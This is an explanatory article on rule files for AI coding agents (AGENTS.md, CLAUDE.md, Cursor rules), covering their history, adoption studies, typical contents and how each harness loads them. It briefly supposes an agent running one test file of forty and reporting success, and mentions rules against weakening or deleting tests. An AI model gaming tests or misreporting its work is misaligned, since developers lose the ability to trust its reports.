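# Rule files for coding agents: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Cursor rules

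## What is a rule file, and how did the practice begin?

A rule file is a text file in a software project that gives AI coding agents standing instructions. The best-known kinds are AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the files in a project's .cursor/rules folder. Developers write the instructions in ordinary sentences, usually as short lists, covering things such as which command runs the tests, how to format the code and which folders to leave alone. The software that runs the agent supplies this text to the model in every session. The practice dates from about 2024 and has spread quickly. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of the popular, active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026.

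### Agents, harnesses and sessions

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the results and carries on until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

An agent's model only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model outputs and applies permission settings. One run of an agent is called a session. The context is all the text available to the model at a given step of a session: the user's request, the files opened so far, the output of commands, and whatever the harness put there at the start. The context has a maximum length.

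A repository is a project's folder of files together with the history of their changes. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history, with a short message from its author. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the project's main version. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, can review the changes before merging them. Rule files are normally kept in the repository, so a developer who commits one shares it with every colleague who has a copy of the project, and with their agents.

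### Why an agent needs standing instructions

Suppose an agent installs a library with the wrong tool on Monday, and the developer corrects it in the chat. The agent switches tools and finishes the task. On Tuesday the developer opens a new session, and the agent uses the wrong tool again. The correction was part of Monday's context and didn't change the model itself, so the agent went back to its default behaviour.

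*Rules*, a documentation page for the AI code editor Cursor, also says that rules are needed because language models keep no memory from one response to the next. Even within a session, the harness has to supply the earlier text again at each step. When a new session begins, the harness starts over and brings back only what it is set up to load.

Zarzycki points out that people who join a project learn its norms through review. Someone tells them which commands to run and what a pull request must contain, and they remember. An agent often starts without that history, so projects write the norms down in a rule file. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a developer types a correction they already typed in the previous session.

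A project could put all this in its README, the introductory file that most repositories already have. The AGENTS.md website calls the format a "README for agents". It says the two files are separate because people want a quick start and a project description, while agents need build steps, test commands and conventions that would clutter a README. A fixed file name also lets the harness find the instructions without the model having to search for them.

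### A five-line example

The following file is for an imaginary web application written in JavaScript. Real files are usually much longer, but these five lines cover different kinds of instruction.

```
1. Install packages with pnpm, not npm.
2. Use named exports.
3. Run the tests before saying a task is done.
4. Never edit files in db/migrations.
5. Ask a maintainer before adding a dependency.
```

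The pnpm rule determines whether the agent uses pnpm or npm. Both are package managers, programs that download the outside libraries a project relies on (its dependencies). Each keeps its own record of the exact versions it installed, so an agent that runs npm here can leave the project with a second record that nobody maintains.

The exports rule governs the form of the code. A JavaScript file can offer its functions to other files under fixed names, or it can offer one item as a "default", which can be given any name in each file that imports it. A reviewer can check which form was used from the finished code alone, and so can a linter, a program that scans code for breaches of style. Cursor's sample rules include almost the same line, although Cursor also advises developers to leave full style guides to a linter.

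The test rule requires the agent to run the tests at a particular point. The finished code can look the same whether or not the agent ran them, so only the session record shows whether it did. An agent can also comply only partly, for instance by running one test file out of forty and then reporting success.

Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database, for example by adding a column. Editing a migration after it has run on the live database doesn't change that database, but any copy a developer later builds from the scripts will differ from it. This is why the fourth line flatly prohibits such edits. An agent follows the rule by leaving old migrations alone, which is easy until a small edit to one is the quickest way to fix a bug.

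The dependency rule requires the most judgement from an agent. The agent has to notice that its plan involves a new library, stop, and leave the decision to a person. If it is running overnight and nobody answers, it must find another way or hand back unfinished work. The migrations rule and the dependency rule are both restraint rules, which require the agent to refrain from an action, decline a task or leave a step to a person.

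Few tasks involve all five lines. Correcting a spelling mistake on a web page requires no migration or new library, so it doesn't show whether an agent obeys the rules about them. A rule is applicable only when the task gives the agent a chance to follow or break it.

The lines also differ in how much they add to what the repository already shows. An agent will probably find pnpm's version record and a codebase full of named exports, and may infer those two rules by itself. It can also find the test command, but not the requirement to run it every time. The code probably won't show that the maintainers want a say over new libraries. Anthropic advises developers to focus on instructions that the agent would not discover by itself, and by that standard the dependency rule is more clearly worth including than the exports rule.

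### From .cursorrules to AGENTS.md

Cursor at first had a single settings box, "Rules for AI", whose text applied to every project a user opened. In a forum thread, *Split "Rules for AI" into Global and Workspace/Project scopes*, a user complained that this left no good place for information about a particular project. The user suggested, among other things, a text file in the project's top folder, like the configuration files that linters already used. Cursor adopted that idea in version 0.32, whose release notes, *Improved Copilot++ UX, New GPT-4 Model*, introduced the .cursorrules file as a place for style guidelines and background on what the team is building. The notes are undated, but they describe a GPT-4 model of 9 April 2024 as having been available in the editor for a couple of days, which puts the release in that month.

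These early files were written for tools that were not yet agents. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), a survey of configuration files in repositories, reports that .cursorrules and copilot-instructions.md, the equivalent for GitHub Copilot, began to appear in 2024, while Cursor and Copilot gained their agentic capabilities only in 2025. A .cursorrules file could shape the code that an assistant suggested, but a line about running the tests was much less useful while developers still ran the tests themselves.

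A single file also had to hold every instruction, relevant or not. In version 0.45 Cursor added the .cursor/rules folder, where a project can keep several rule files and the agent can pick out those relevant to the task. Rie (2025), in a reply on Cursor's forum on 28 January 2025, described these project rules as new in that version. A post in another thread there, *Using the "project-rules" in 0.45.2*, explained that a rule could now cover one file type or one directory, and that the folder would eventually replace .cursorrules. By September 2025 Cursor had marked .cursorrules as legacy but still supported it. Cursor's *Rules*, a help page from 2026, still describes the file's deprecation as a future change and explains how users can move their text out of it.

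CLAUDE.md is the rule file for Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025. Much like Cursor's rules, it held project instructions in a committed file, but its name tied it to one company's product. Teams whose members used different agents could end up maintaining the same rules in several places.

OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025, and Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*, the format's project page, records the first commit on 19 August. OpenAI (2025) says the format met Codex's need for a predictable place to look for a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements. According to the AGENTS.md website, the format grew out of work by several groups, including the makers of Codex, Cursor, the coding agents Amp and Factory, and Google's agent Jules. Both accounts could be true if the need came from Codex and the other groups agreed on the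 name. The format specifies little beyond that name, since an AGENTS.md file is plain Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists) and has no required fields.

Cursor soon began reading AGENTS.md, at first only from a project's top folder, but Claude Code did not. In *Feature Request*, posted on Claude Code's public issue tracker, DylanLIiii asked Anthropic to support AGENTS.md because other tools were settling on it and CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one tool.

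On 9 December 2025 OpenAI gave the format to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. The founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) lists two other contributions: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. OpenAI said it wanted no single company to control the format's direction. The foundation now oversees the format, but each vendor still decides when its own harness reads the file and how it treats the text.

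Anthropic co-founded the body that took charge of AGENTS.md, but in June 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still told users that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. Teams that wanted one shared text had to create a CLAUDE.md that imported or linked to AGENTS.md. Many projects adopted AGENTS.md anyway. Zarzycki found that most repositories new to rule files started with CLAUDE.md in the first eight months of 2025, but with AGENTS.md from May 2026.

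Zarzycki dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to 18 September 2026. In its changelog entry for that day, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in a project with no CLAUDE.md. Five days later the company extended the feature to sessions that reach the model through other providers, such as Amazon Bedrock, and to users who have turned off usage reporting. If a repository contains both files, Claude Code by default reads only CLAUDE.md, unless that file imports AGENTS.md. Cursor reads both files and its own rules folder.

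### Chat instructions, agent notes, permission settings and hooks

Developers have other ways to influence an agent, and several of them can contain exactly the same words as a rule file.

A chat instruction is one that the user types during a session, and it normally applies only to that session. Under the AGENTS.md conventions, it should override the rule file if the two conflict. If a user types "use npm this once", that is an exception to the rule file, and the agent is right to run npm.

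Some agents also write notes for themselves and load them in later sessions. Claude Code calls this auto memory. The word "memory" has caused some confusion, because in October 2025 Anthropic also called a team's shared CLAUDE.md "project memory". Its current documentation says that people write CLAUDE.md to instruct the agent, while Claude writes auto memory from their corrections and preferences. If a developer tells Claude Code in the chat to remember to use pnpm, the agent saves that to its own notes by default. Those notes stay on one machine, so colleagues don't receive them. To make it a rule for the team, the developer has to ask Claude to add it to CLAUDE.md or edit the file by hand, and then commit the change.

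Permission settings tell the harness which tools, commands or file paths the agent may use. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command, and it can block the action. Both are forms of enforcement because software checks or blocks the action regardless of what the model chooses. A rule file can't enforce anything. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and Cursor warns that AI guidance should not be a team's only security control. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, which draws on daily use at the Cooperative Computing Lab, a university research group, similarly treats rules as strong guidance from which the model can still drift.

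If the migrations rule exists only in the rule file, the model reads it but may not follow it. With a hook that rejects changes to db/migrations, the harness blocks the edit even if the model attempts it.

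## Who uses rule files, and what do they write in them?

About a quarter of popular, active open-source projects had a rule file by October 2026, and the share was much higher among the best-known ones. Nearly all of these files contain rules, but almost half of a typical file consists of project descriptions, commands and pointers to other documents. Both findings come from Zarzycki's census. Like most research on rule files, it covers only public code, so researchers know much less about the rule files in companies' private repositories.

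### How many projects have a rule file

Zarzycki used GitHub's search to list every public repository that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity), a change in the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. The list excluded archived projects and copies of other projects. Of the 22,854 repositories left, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder. The share was 23.2% among repositories with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with over 100,000.

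Adoption also varies by language, from 40.8% of TypeScript projects to 13.0% of C projects. Projects about language models or agents made up 27.9% of adopters, compared with 13.3% of similar projects without a file. Differences in project age and activity explain part of that gap, but some of it remained when Zarzycki controlled for them and excluded projects that make tools for agents. Counting every other format as well raises overall adoption only to 29.1%. Copilot's instruction file was in 4.5% of repositories and a .cursor/rules folder in 1.5%.

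Earlier estimates are far lower. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) found rule files in 5% of 10,000 popular, mature repositories in late 2025. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found them in 2,586 of 32,564 repositories, about 8%, in February 2026. *GHAgentFiles* (Cardoen, Mens and Decan) presents a collection of 165,281 repositories for other researchers to use, 15% of which had rule files by 1 July 2026.

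Timing accounts for much of the difference. Zarzycki dated the oldest surviving rule file in each adopting repository, and nearly four in five of those files were from 2026. Going by these dates, only about 1,300 of the 22,854 repositories (just under 6%) had a rule file at the end of 2025, which is close to the share Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found at the time.

The results also depend on which repositories each study included. Galster and colleagues accepted only projects that began before 2024, had at least two contributors and showed signs of organised engineering in their README, so they missed newer projects that had used agents from the start. Cardoen and colleagues required 300 commits but no minimum number of stars, so their collection includes many less popular projects. Rule files are rarer in such projects, although Cardoen and colleagues also looked for these files in every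 folder, not just the top one.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures because it sampled projects where agents were already at work. Its 1,000 repositories came from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests submitted by coding agents. Rule files appeared in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. Zarzycki cites another estimate of only 21.7% for repositories that use agents, so the rate is still unsettled. By either estimate, agents often work in projects that have no rule file.

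| Study | Time of count | Repositories | Share with a rule file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | late 2025 | 10,000 popular and mature | 5% |
| Galster and colleagues | February 2026 | 32,564 engineered projects begun before 2024 | 8% |
| Cardoen and colleagues | July 2026 | 165,281 with at least 300 commits | 15% |
| Zarzycki | October 2026 | 22,854 with at least 1,000 stars | 26.3% |
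| Shanto and colleagues | 2026 | 1,000 with pull requests by agents | 50.2% and 66.2% |

### What the files contain

Zarzycki treated a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as a single text. The median text had 818 words, but a tenth of the texts had fewer than about 160 and another tenth had more than 3,000.

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 split the texts into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction. A stronger model, Sonnet 5.5, classified the statements in a sample of files, and the main estimates come from 992 repositories in that sample. At least one rule appeared in 98.2% of repositories. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions of the project and 17.6% were references, such as commands or pointers to other documents.

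Three other research groups have sorted the contents of rule files, and each drew its sample differently. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) also started from AIDev, kept repositories with at least five stars, and collected 2,303 files written for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Two people then read 332 of the files and marked which of 16 types of instruction each contained.

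In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) used the code search engine Sourcegraph to find .mdc files, the format Cursor uses for its newer rules. After removing empty, duplicate and non-English files, they were left with 401 repositories. They developed their categories by hand on 30 of these and had a language model label the rest line by line.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, searched by keyword for projects built with one of five AI code editors, including Cursor and Windsurf. From the 25,587 repositories they found, they kept the 83 that had rule files and an explicit statement that an AI editor was used to build the project. They divided those files into 7,310 separate rules. Half of the 83 projects had a single contributor and 60% had fewer than 50 commits, so the sample mostly represents people building small projects with a lot of AI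 help.

The next table lists the seven subjects Zarzycki found rules on most often, each with a real rule from one of the other studies.

| Subject | Projects with such a rule | Example | Source of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | "Use UPPER SNAKE CASE for constants" | Cai and colleagues |
| Build, environment and delivery | 72.6% | "Use environment variables for all API keys and configuration" | Cai and colleagues |
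| Agent workflow and conduct | 67.3% | "Always ask clarifying questions when you don't have full context" | Jiang and Nam |
| Documentation | 61.7% | "Add inline comments explaining non-obvious code" | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues |
| Testing | 60.2% | "Run tests before committing" | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% | "Never commit directly to the main branch" | Mohsenimofidi and colleagues |
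| Project knowledge | 54.3% | "Business logic should reside in `src/core`" | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues |

These percentages are rough. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before looking at the models' answers, and agreed with the models on the broad subject in only 43 to 50% of cases. The models agreed with each other much more often, but they all came from one company and could share the same biases. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a statement like "Run tests before committing" could reasonably count as testing, version control or agent workflow. Only one person did the check by hand, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree.

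Zarzycki and the models agreed more often on what was a rule and what was a description, matching in 82 to 83% of cases when references were left out. The finding that nearly every project writes rules is therefore much more reliable than the exact share of projects that write rules about testing.

### Security, performance and architecture

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found instructions about testing in 75.9% of the rule files they studied, about architecture in 68.1%, and about how to build and run the software in 63.0%. Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% covered performance. They conclude that developers use the files to make agents functional but include few guardrails to keep the code secure or fast.

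Jiang and Nam reported quite different figures, with security in 34% of repositories and performance in 43%. They counted a repository if any line in any of its Cursor rules addressed the subject, and the average repository had almost five rule files. The two subjects also make up a small share of the lines in their data, about 2% and 3%.

Zarzycki applied the 16 types from *Agent READMEs* to the newer and more popular projects in the census. After correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many labels, Zarzycki estimated that about 28% of files contained security instructions, compared with 17% in the comparable part of the older sample. Most files still lack them, but the shortage may be less severe in popular projects. A team without a security rule isn't necessarily neglecting security, because it may rely on automatic scanners instead.

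Cai and colleagues compared what developers write in rule files with what they say is important. They emailed people who had edited rule files in public repositories and received 99 usable answers from 2,140 delivered invitations. Respondents rated the importance of 25 categories of rule from 1 to 5. System architecture was rated highest, at 4.25, but made up only 2.7% of the rules in the 83 projects they studied. The largest category, with 9.3% of the rules, was workflow conventions, such as the steps to complete before a commit, and its rating was in the lowest quarter.

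Cai and colleagues suggest that developers add rules when something visibly goes wrong, and a misplaced file or badly formatted function is easy to spot. This is plausible, especially since 48 of the 99 respondents said they add rules when the AI makes mistakes. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because even the lowest-rated category scored 3.61 and no category departed significantly from the overall relationship between ratings and rule counts. The respondents also may not have written the 7,310 rules.

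A count of rules can also understate architecture. One project in the sample describes its whole structure in one line, as a chain from "Gateway" to "Hardware", while a commit procedure can take several lines. This would explain how architecture can appear in most of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read but make up a small share of individual rules.

### General advice and instructions for the model

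Jiang and Nam grouped the contents of Cursor rules into five themes. General guidelines appeared in 89% of repositories, project information in 85%, project conventions in 84%, and instructions aimed specifically at a language model in 50%. Examples also appeared in 50%, but their true share is higher because the researchers removed code blocks before the analysis.

The guidelines include advice such as "Cache expensive operations" and "Maintain module separation of concerns". Jiang and Nam remark that any experienced developer already knows this. A current model has very likely seen such advice many times in training. Conventions are more specific to a project or its tools, as in "Favor the use of functional components over class components". An agent might otherwise choose either form, so a rule like this is more likely to change the result.

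The instructions for the model include "Respond in Chinese" and roles, such as being an expert in Python. Some restrict what the model does. For example, one project's rule file includes "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful", because its developer wanted to run that step by hand or ask for it explicitly.

Many projects also include rules about the rule file itself. Zarzycki found these in 44.3% of repositories. One example, from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample, is "AI agents should update this file whenever they learn something new".

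### How developers word their rules

Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read all 50 sections on conventions in their sample of AGENTS.md files and distinguished five styles. Some sentences only describe the project, as in "This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline", and the agent has to infer that it should follow the guideline. Others give a direct order, such as "Follow the existing code style and conventions". Prohibitions forbid something, such as committing to the main branch. Conditional rules apply only in certain situations, as in "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs." (Reflection lets a program inspect its own code.) The fifth style adds an explanation, as in "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments".

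Zarzycki's census uses the word "directive" for any statement with binding force, from a strict requirement to a permission. In the census, 77.8% of projects prohibit something, but prohibitions make up only 15.8% of an average project's directives. The most common form of directive is a plain order without a word like "must" or "never".

Rule files give no reason for 74.0% of their directives, although 82.9% of projects explain at least one. Only 10.8% of projects cite a past incident or other evidence for a rule. Without a reason, readers have to guess when a rule doesn't apply. If they know that fixed waits are banned because they cause timing problems on the test servers, they can work out that a fixed wait in a throwaway script does no harm. The census didn't test whether agents also behave differently when they get a reason.

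Rules about working with others are often quite concrete. Of the files with rules about pull-request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence that the change works. Of those with rules about commit messages, 36.7% require Conventional Commits, a format in which each message starts with a type such as "fix:". Some rules about writing tests seem intended to stop the agent from taking shortcuts. Of the files with rules about writing tests, 8.1% prohibit trivial tests and 4.9% prohibit skipping, weakening or deleting tests.

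Projects disagree about whether an agent should get credit for its work. Some agents add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author. Among files with commit-message rules, 7.4% prohibit this kind of attribution and 3.5% require it. But among files with rules for pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure of AI use and 1.9% prohibit it. The two groups are mostly different projects, so this is a disagreement between projects more than inconsistency within them. Researchers who measure AI use by counting co-author lines can mistake a project that bans the lines for one that uses no agents.

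### Where the text comes from

Developers often get an agent to write the first draft. Claude Code and Codex both have an /init command that examines a repository and writes a rule file for it. Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of projects, most often the standard opening line that Claude Code's version writes.

Software frameworks sometimes add text to rule files too. In 44 projects, the development server of the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that the framework's programming interface may differ from what the model learned in training.

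In 17.7% of projects, the commit that created the rule file carried an agent's signature. A third of projects show some trace of a generator, a tool or an agent, or have paragraphs shared word for word with another project. That figure doesn't measure how much of the text a machine wrote, because a developer may dictate every rule to an agent that then signs the commit, and chatbot text pasted in by hand leaves no trace.

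The true share written with AI help could well be higher. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 71 of 99 people said they generate rules with AI and then refine them, while 35 said they write rules from scratch. People could choose more than one answer.

Copying is also common. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of the lines in the Cursor rules they collected were exact duplicates of other lines in the collection. Some came from the documentation of libraries the projects used, and others from public template collections. A few files still contained a chatbot's replies to the user, including one line that began "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern".

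### How the files change

Zarzycki found that 81.8% of the popular projects in the census had edited the text of their rule files after creating them, and projects that had started from a generator did so about as often as the rest. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues had earlier found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed, but they looked only a few months after the format's release, when many of the files were new. Shanto and colleagues report a single recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed.

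Companies may maintain their rule files less carefully than popular open-source projects do. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had not changed since they were first committed. That study counted individual files, possibly including some that rarely need editing, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Zarzycki's.

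When developers edit a rule file, they mostly add to it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 later commits to rule files and found new instructions in 66, reworded instructions in 32 and deletions in 19. A typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words and removed fewer than 15.

Cai and colleagues tracked 1,540 changes to individual rules and identified the reason for 511 of them. The most common reason was to extend the rules to a new part of the project or a new feature of the editor (29%), followed by giving the AI background knowledge it lacked (26%). Only 6% corrected the AI's mistakes, yet in the survey, 78% of developers named correcting mistakes as a main reason for changing their rules.

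Cai and colleagues attribute this to developers remembering frustrating errors better than routine upkeep. The method could also produce part of the gap. The survey let developers choose several primary triggers but didn't ask how often each one led to a change, so a developer who extends the rules much more often than they correct them could still tick both boxes. The researchers could also identify the reason for a change only if the commit message or the other files in the commit revealed it. This makes a rule added for a new module easier to classify than one added in annoyance under the message "update rules".

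The 83 projects also followed their own rules more closely after changing them. For 160 rules that a simple script could in principle check, average compliance, as measured with a language model, rose from 49% in the commits before the change to 72% in the commits after it. Developers may have tidied the code themselves when they changed a rule, so the rise doesn't show how much the agent's behavior changed.

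Developers seldom changed security and performance rules, but about six in ten of those changes were deletions. Cai and colleagues suspect that such rules are too vague to help and that teams use testing and code-scanning tools instead.

Few other rules get removed, so the files tend to grow. Chakrabarti (2026) tracked individual instructions over their lifetimes in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* and calls this pattern "catastrophic remembering". According to Cai and colleagues' summary of that work, developers find it easier to remove an instruction if someone recorded the reason for it. Most directives in the census have no recorded reason. Without one, a maintainer can't easily tell whether a rule still prevents a problem, so keeping it is safer.

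Projects with two separate rule files must also keep them consistent. In the census, 2,388 projects had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. Most simply pointed one file at the other, but 598 maintained separate content in each. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different rule files in the same repository and found that 16.1% gave different guidance. In Dawarich, an open-source location-history app, AGENTS.md specified Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md required Biome. A developer using Codex and a colleague using Claude Code could therefore get differently formatted code from the same repository.

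## How does a rule file reach the agent?

The harness copies the text of a project's rule files into the model's context, where the model reads it before choosing its actions. Ordinary code does nearly all of this loading, and each product's code does it differently, so two agents in the same repository can receive different rules. An agent can also miss a rule without anyone noticing.

### From the file to the action

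*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness assembled the model's input and acted on its output as of January 2026. Other coding agents follow the same broad steps.

| Step | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find | The harness looks for certain file names in certain folders. | Code |
| 2. Select | The harness picks the files that apply to this session or to the files in use. | Code, except for some Cursor rules |
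| 3. Join | The harness combines the selected texts in a set order. | Code |
| 4. Place | The harness puts the result in the context, along with the vendor's own instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. | Code |
| 5. Choose | The model reads the context and either requests an action, such as running a command, or writes a closing message. | The model |
| 6. Act | The harness carries out the action if the permission settings and hooks allow it, adds the output to the context and goes back to step 5. | Code |

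The harness doesn't compare the agent's actions with the rules. Suppose the rule file requires pnpm and the model issues the command `npm install`. The harness checks that command only against the permission settings and any hooks, and if they allow it, npm runs.

Codex hands control back to the user when the model writes a message instead of requesting another action. Even if the context includes the line "Run the tests before saying a task is done", the loop Bolin describes doesn't check that the tests ran before that message. The AGENTS.md website says agents will attempt to run the test commands listed in the file, but in this loop the commands run only if the model requests them.

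Each new input that Codex sends to the model begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation. The rules therefore stay near the start while the record of the agent's work grows after them. In a long session, hundreds of commands and their output may follow the line about pnpm.

The harness also labels each message with a role. OpenAI's interface has four roles, system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority. Codex describes the limits on its command tool in a developer message, but puts the project's rules in a user message, the same role as the user's own request. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions to the model. Users can add text to the system prompt itself by starting Claude Code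 with the option `--append-system-prompt`. Cursor calls its rules "system-level instructions" and places them at the start of the context.

### Cursor

Cursor's documentation from August 2026 describes four ways a rule can load. Each project rule is an .mdc file in .cursor/rules. The file starts with a short block of settings, called frontmatter, followed by the rule itself in Markdown. The settings determine when the rule enters the context.

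| Rule type | Setting | When the text enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Always Apply | `alwaysApply: true` | In every chat |
| Apply to Specific Files | `globs`, a list of path patterns | When a matching file is in the context |
| Apply Intelligently | `description` only | When the model judges from the description that the rule is relevant |
| Apply Manually | None of these | When the user mentions the rule by name with an @ |

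"Apply Intelligently" is the exception in step 2. Cursor shows the model a description of the rule, and the model decides whether to load the rest. Such a rule fails if the model doesn't load it, or loads it but doesn't follow it.

Pattern matching depends on code alone, but the pattern has to be correct. The pattern `*.ts` matches only TypeScript files in the top folder, while `**/*.ts` matches them at any depth. If a project keeps all its code under `src`, a rule with the pattern `*.ts` will never load.

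A rule attached to a file pattern can load too late, even if the pattern is correct. For example, a team might attach "Ask a maintainer before adding a dependency" to package.json, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies. An agent can add a library with a pnpm command without first opening package.json, so the rule may not be in the context when the agent runs the command. It is safer to have rules about commands always apply.

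Cursor also has user rules, which apply to one person across projects, and team rules, which an administrator manages from a dashboard. Administrators can tick "Enforce this rule" to stop team members from switching a rule off, but this controls only whether the text loads.

Cursor applies an AGENTS.md in a subfolder when the agent works with files in that folder or below it. According to Cursor, a CLAUDE.md applies to every conversation, whatever its frontmatter contains.

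Cursor sends rules only to its agent chat. They don't apply to Tab, which completes code as the developer types, to Inline Edit, which rewrites a selected passage, or to Bugbot, which reviews pull requests. Tab may therefore suggest a default export in a project whose rules require named exports, because its model never received the rule.

### Claude Code

When a session starts, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user launched it and in every folder above that. According to its documentation from 24 November 2026, it joins the files starting with the highest folder, so the text closest to the launch folder comes last. An organisation's centrally managed file and the user's personal file come before the project's files. A CLAUDE.local.md, which holds one developer's uncommitted notes on a project, comes directly after the CLAUDE.md in the same folder.

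Claude Code loads a rule file in a subfolder when the agent reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder, rather than at launch. Viewing a single file with a simple command such as `cat` counts as reading it.

Projects can split their instructions into Markdown files in .claude/rules. These load at launch unless they have a `paths` setting, which works much like Cursor's patterns and delays loading until the agent uses a matching file.

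A CLAUDE.md can also import another file with a line such as `@docs/testing.md`. The harness replaces the line with the contents of that file, and imported files can import others, up to four steps deep. Importing helps organise a long rule file, but it doesn't save space in the context because all the text still loads.

If CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md with `@AGENTS.md`, the harness inserts that file's text every time. If it just says "Read AGENTS.md before you start", the model receives only that sentence and has to decide whether to open the file, and agents seldom look for rules that the harness hasn't loaded.

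Claude Code removes HTML comments from a rule file before passing it to the model, unless they are inside a code block. Maintainers can use these comments to record why they added a rule without using up context, but the model won't see the reason.

Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, but the harness doesn't truncate longer files. At launch, it loads files of up to 4 MiB in full, which is far more text than any sensible rule file contains, and skips larger ones.

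Files that load during the session have a much lower limit. With a context window of 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the limit is 40,000 characters per file. With a window of a million tokens, it is 150,000 characters on most recent models. If a file is longer, the model receives only the beginning and an instruction to read the rest, which it may not follow.

### Codex

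Codex starts with a personal AGENTS.md in the user's settings folder. It then adds the rule file from each folder on the way down from the project's top folder to the one where the user started Codex, according to a summary of Bolin's post by ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems. To find the top folder, Codex goes upwards until it reaches a folder containing .git, where the Git version-control system keeps the project's history. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains how to choose a different marker.

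This search doesn't cover folders below the starting point. If a user starts Codex in the top folder, it loads only the top AGENTS.md, even if the task concerns a subfolder with its own file. Starting Codex inside the subfolder loads both. The AGENTS.md website says that agents automatically read the AGENTS.md nearest to the file they are editing, which is true of Codex only when the user starts it where the search will reach that AGENTS.md.

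A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* set a default limit of 32,768 bytes for text from AGENTS.md, and OpenAI listed the same figure in September. Users can raise the limit and specify other file names for Codex to try in folders that have no AGENTS.md.

According to Vaughan's March 2026 blog post *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem*, the limit applies to the combined text of all the files. Codex joins the files from the top folder downwards and drops any text over the limit, so the most specific instructions, which come last, are lost first.

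Most projects shouldn't exceed the limit. It allows roughly 5,000 words of ordinary English, and most top-level files in Zarzycki's census are much shorter. A project with several long nested files could still go over.

### GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI

Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, gained support for AGENTS.md on 28 August 2025. A project can have one AGENTS.md file at the top level and others in subfolders, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). The agent also reads GitHub's own formats: .github/copilot-instructions.md for the whole repository and files ending in .instructions.md for particular paths. If a path-specific file matches the file Copilot is working on, Copilot uses both that file and the general instructions, according to GitHub's undated documentation.

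Other Copilot features read fewer files. Another undated GitHub page, *Support for different types of custom instructions*, lists personal instructions, organisation instructions and copilot-instructions.md for Copilot Chat on GitHub.com, but not AGENTS.md. A team that keeps all its rules in AGENTS.md can therefore get different answers from Copilot Chat and the coding agent.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, looks for files named GEMINI.md. Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, as of August 2026, describes a personal file, files in the workspace and the folders above it, and files that load when a tool opens something in their folder. Gemini CLI joins them and sends the result with every prompt. The guide mentions no size limit. Gemini CLI reads AGENTS.md only if the user adds that name to a settings file, so by default it loads none of the project's rules if AGENTS.md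 is the repository's only rule file.

### What "precedence" means

Vendors often publish an order of precedence for conflicting instructions. Cursor ranks team rules first, then project rules, then user rules. When AGENTS.md files in different folders conflict, the nearest or most specific one takes precedence, according to Cursor, GitHub and the AGENTS.md website.

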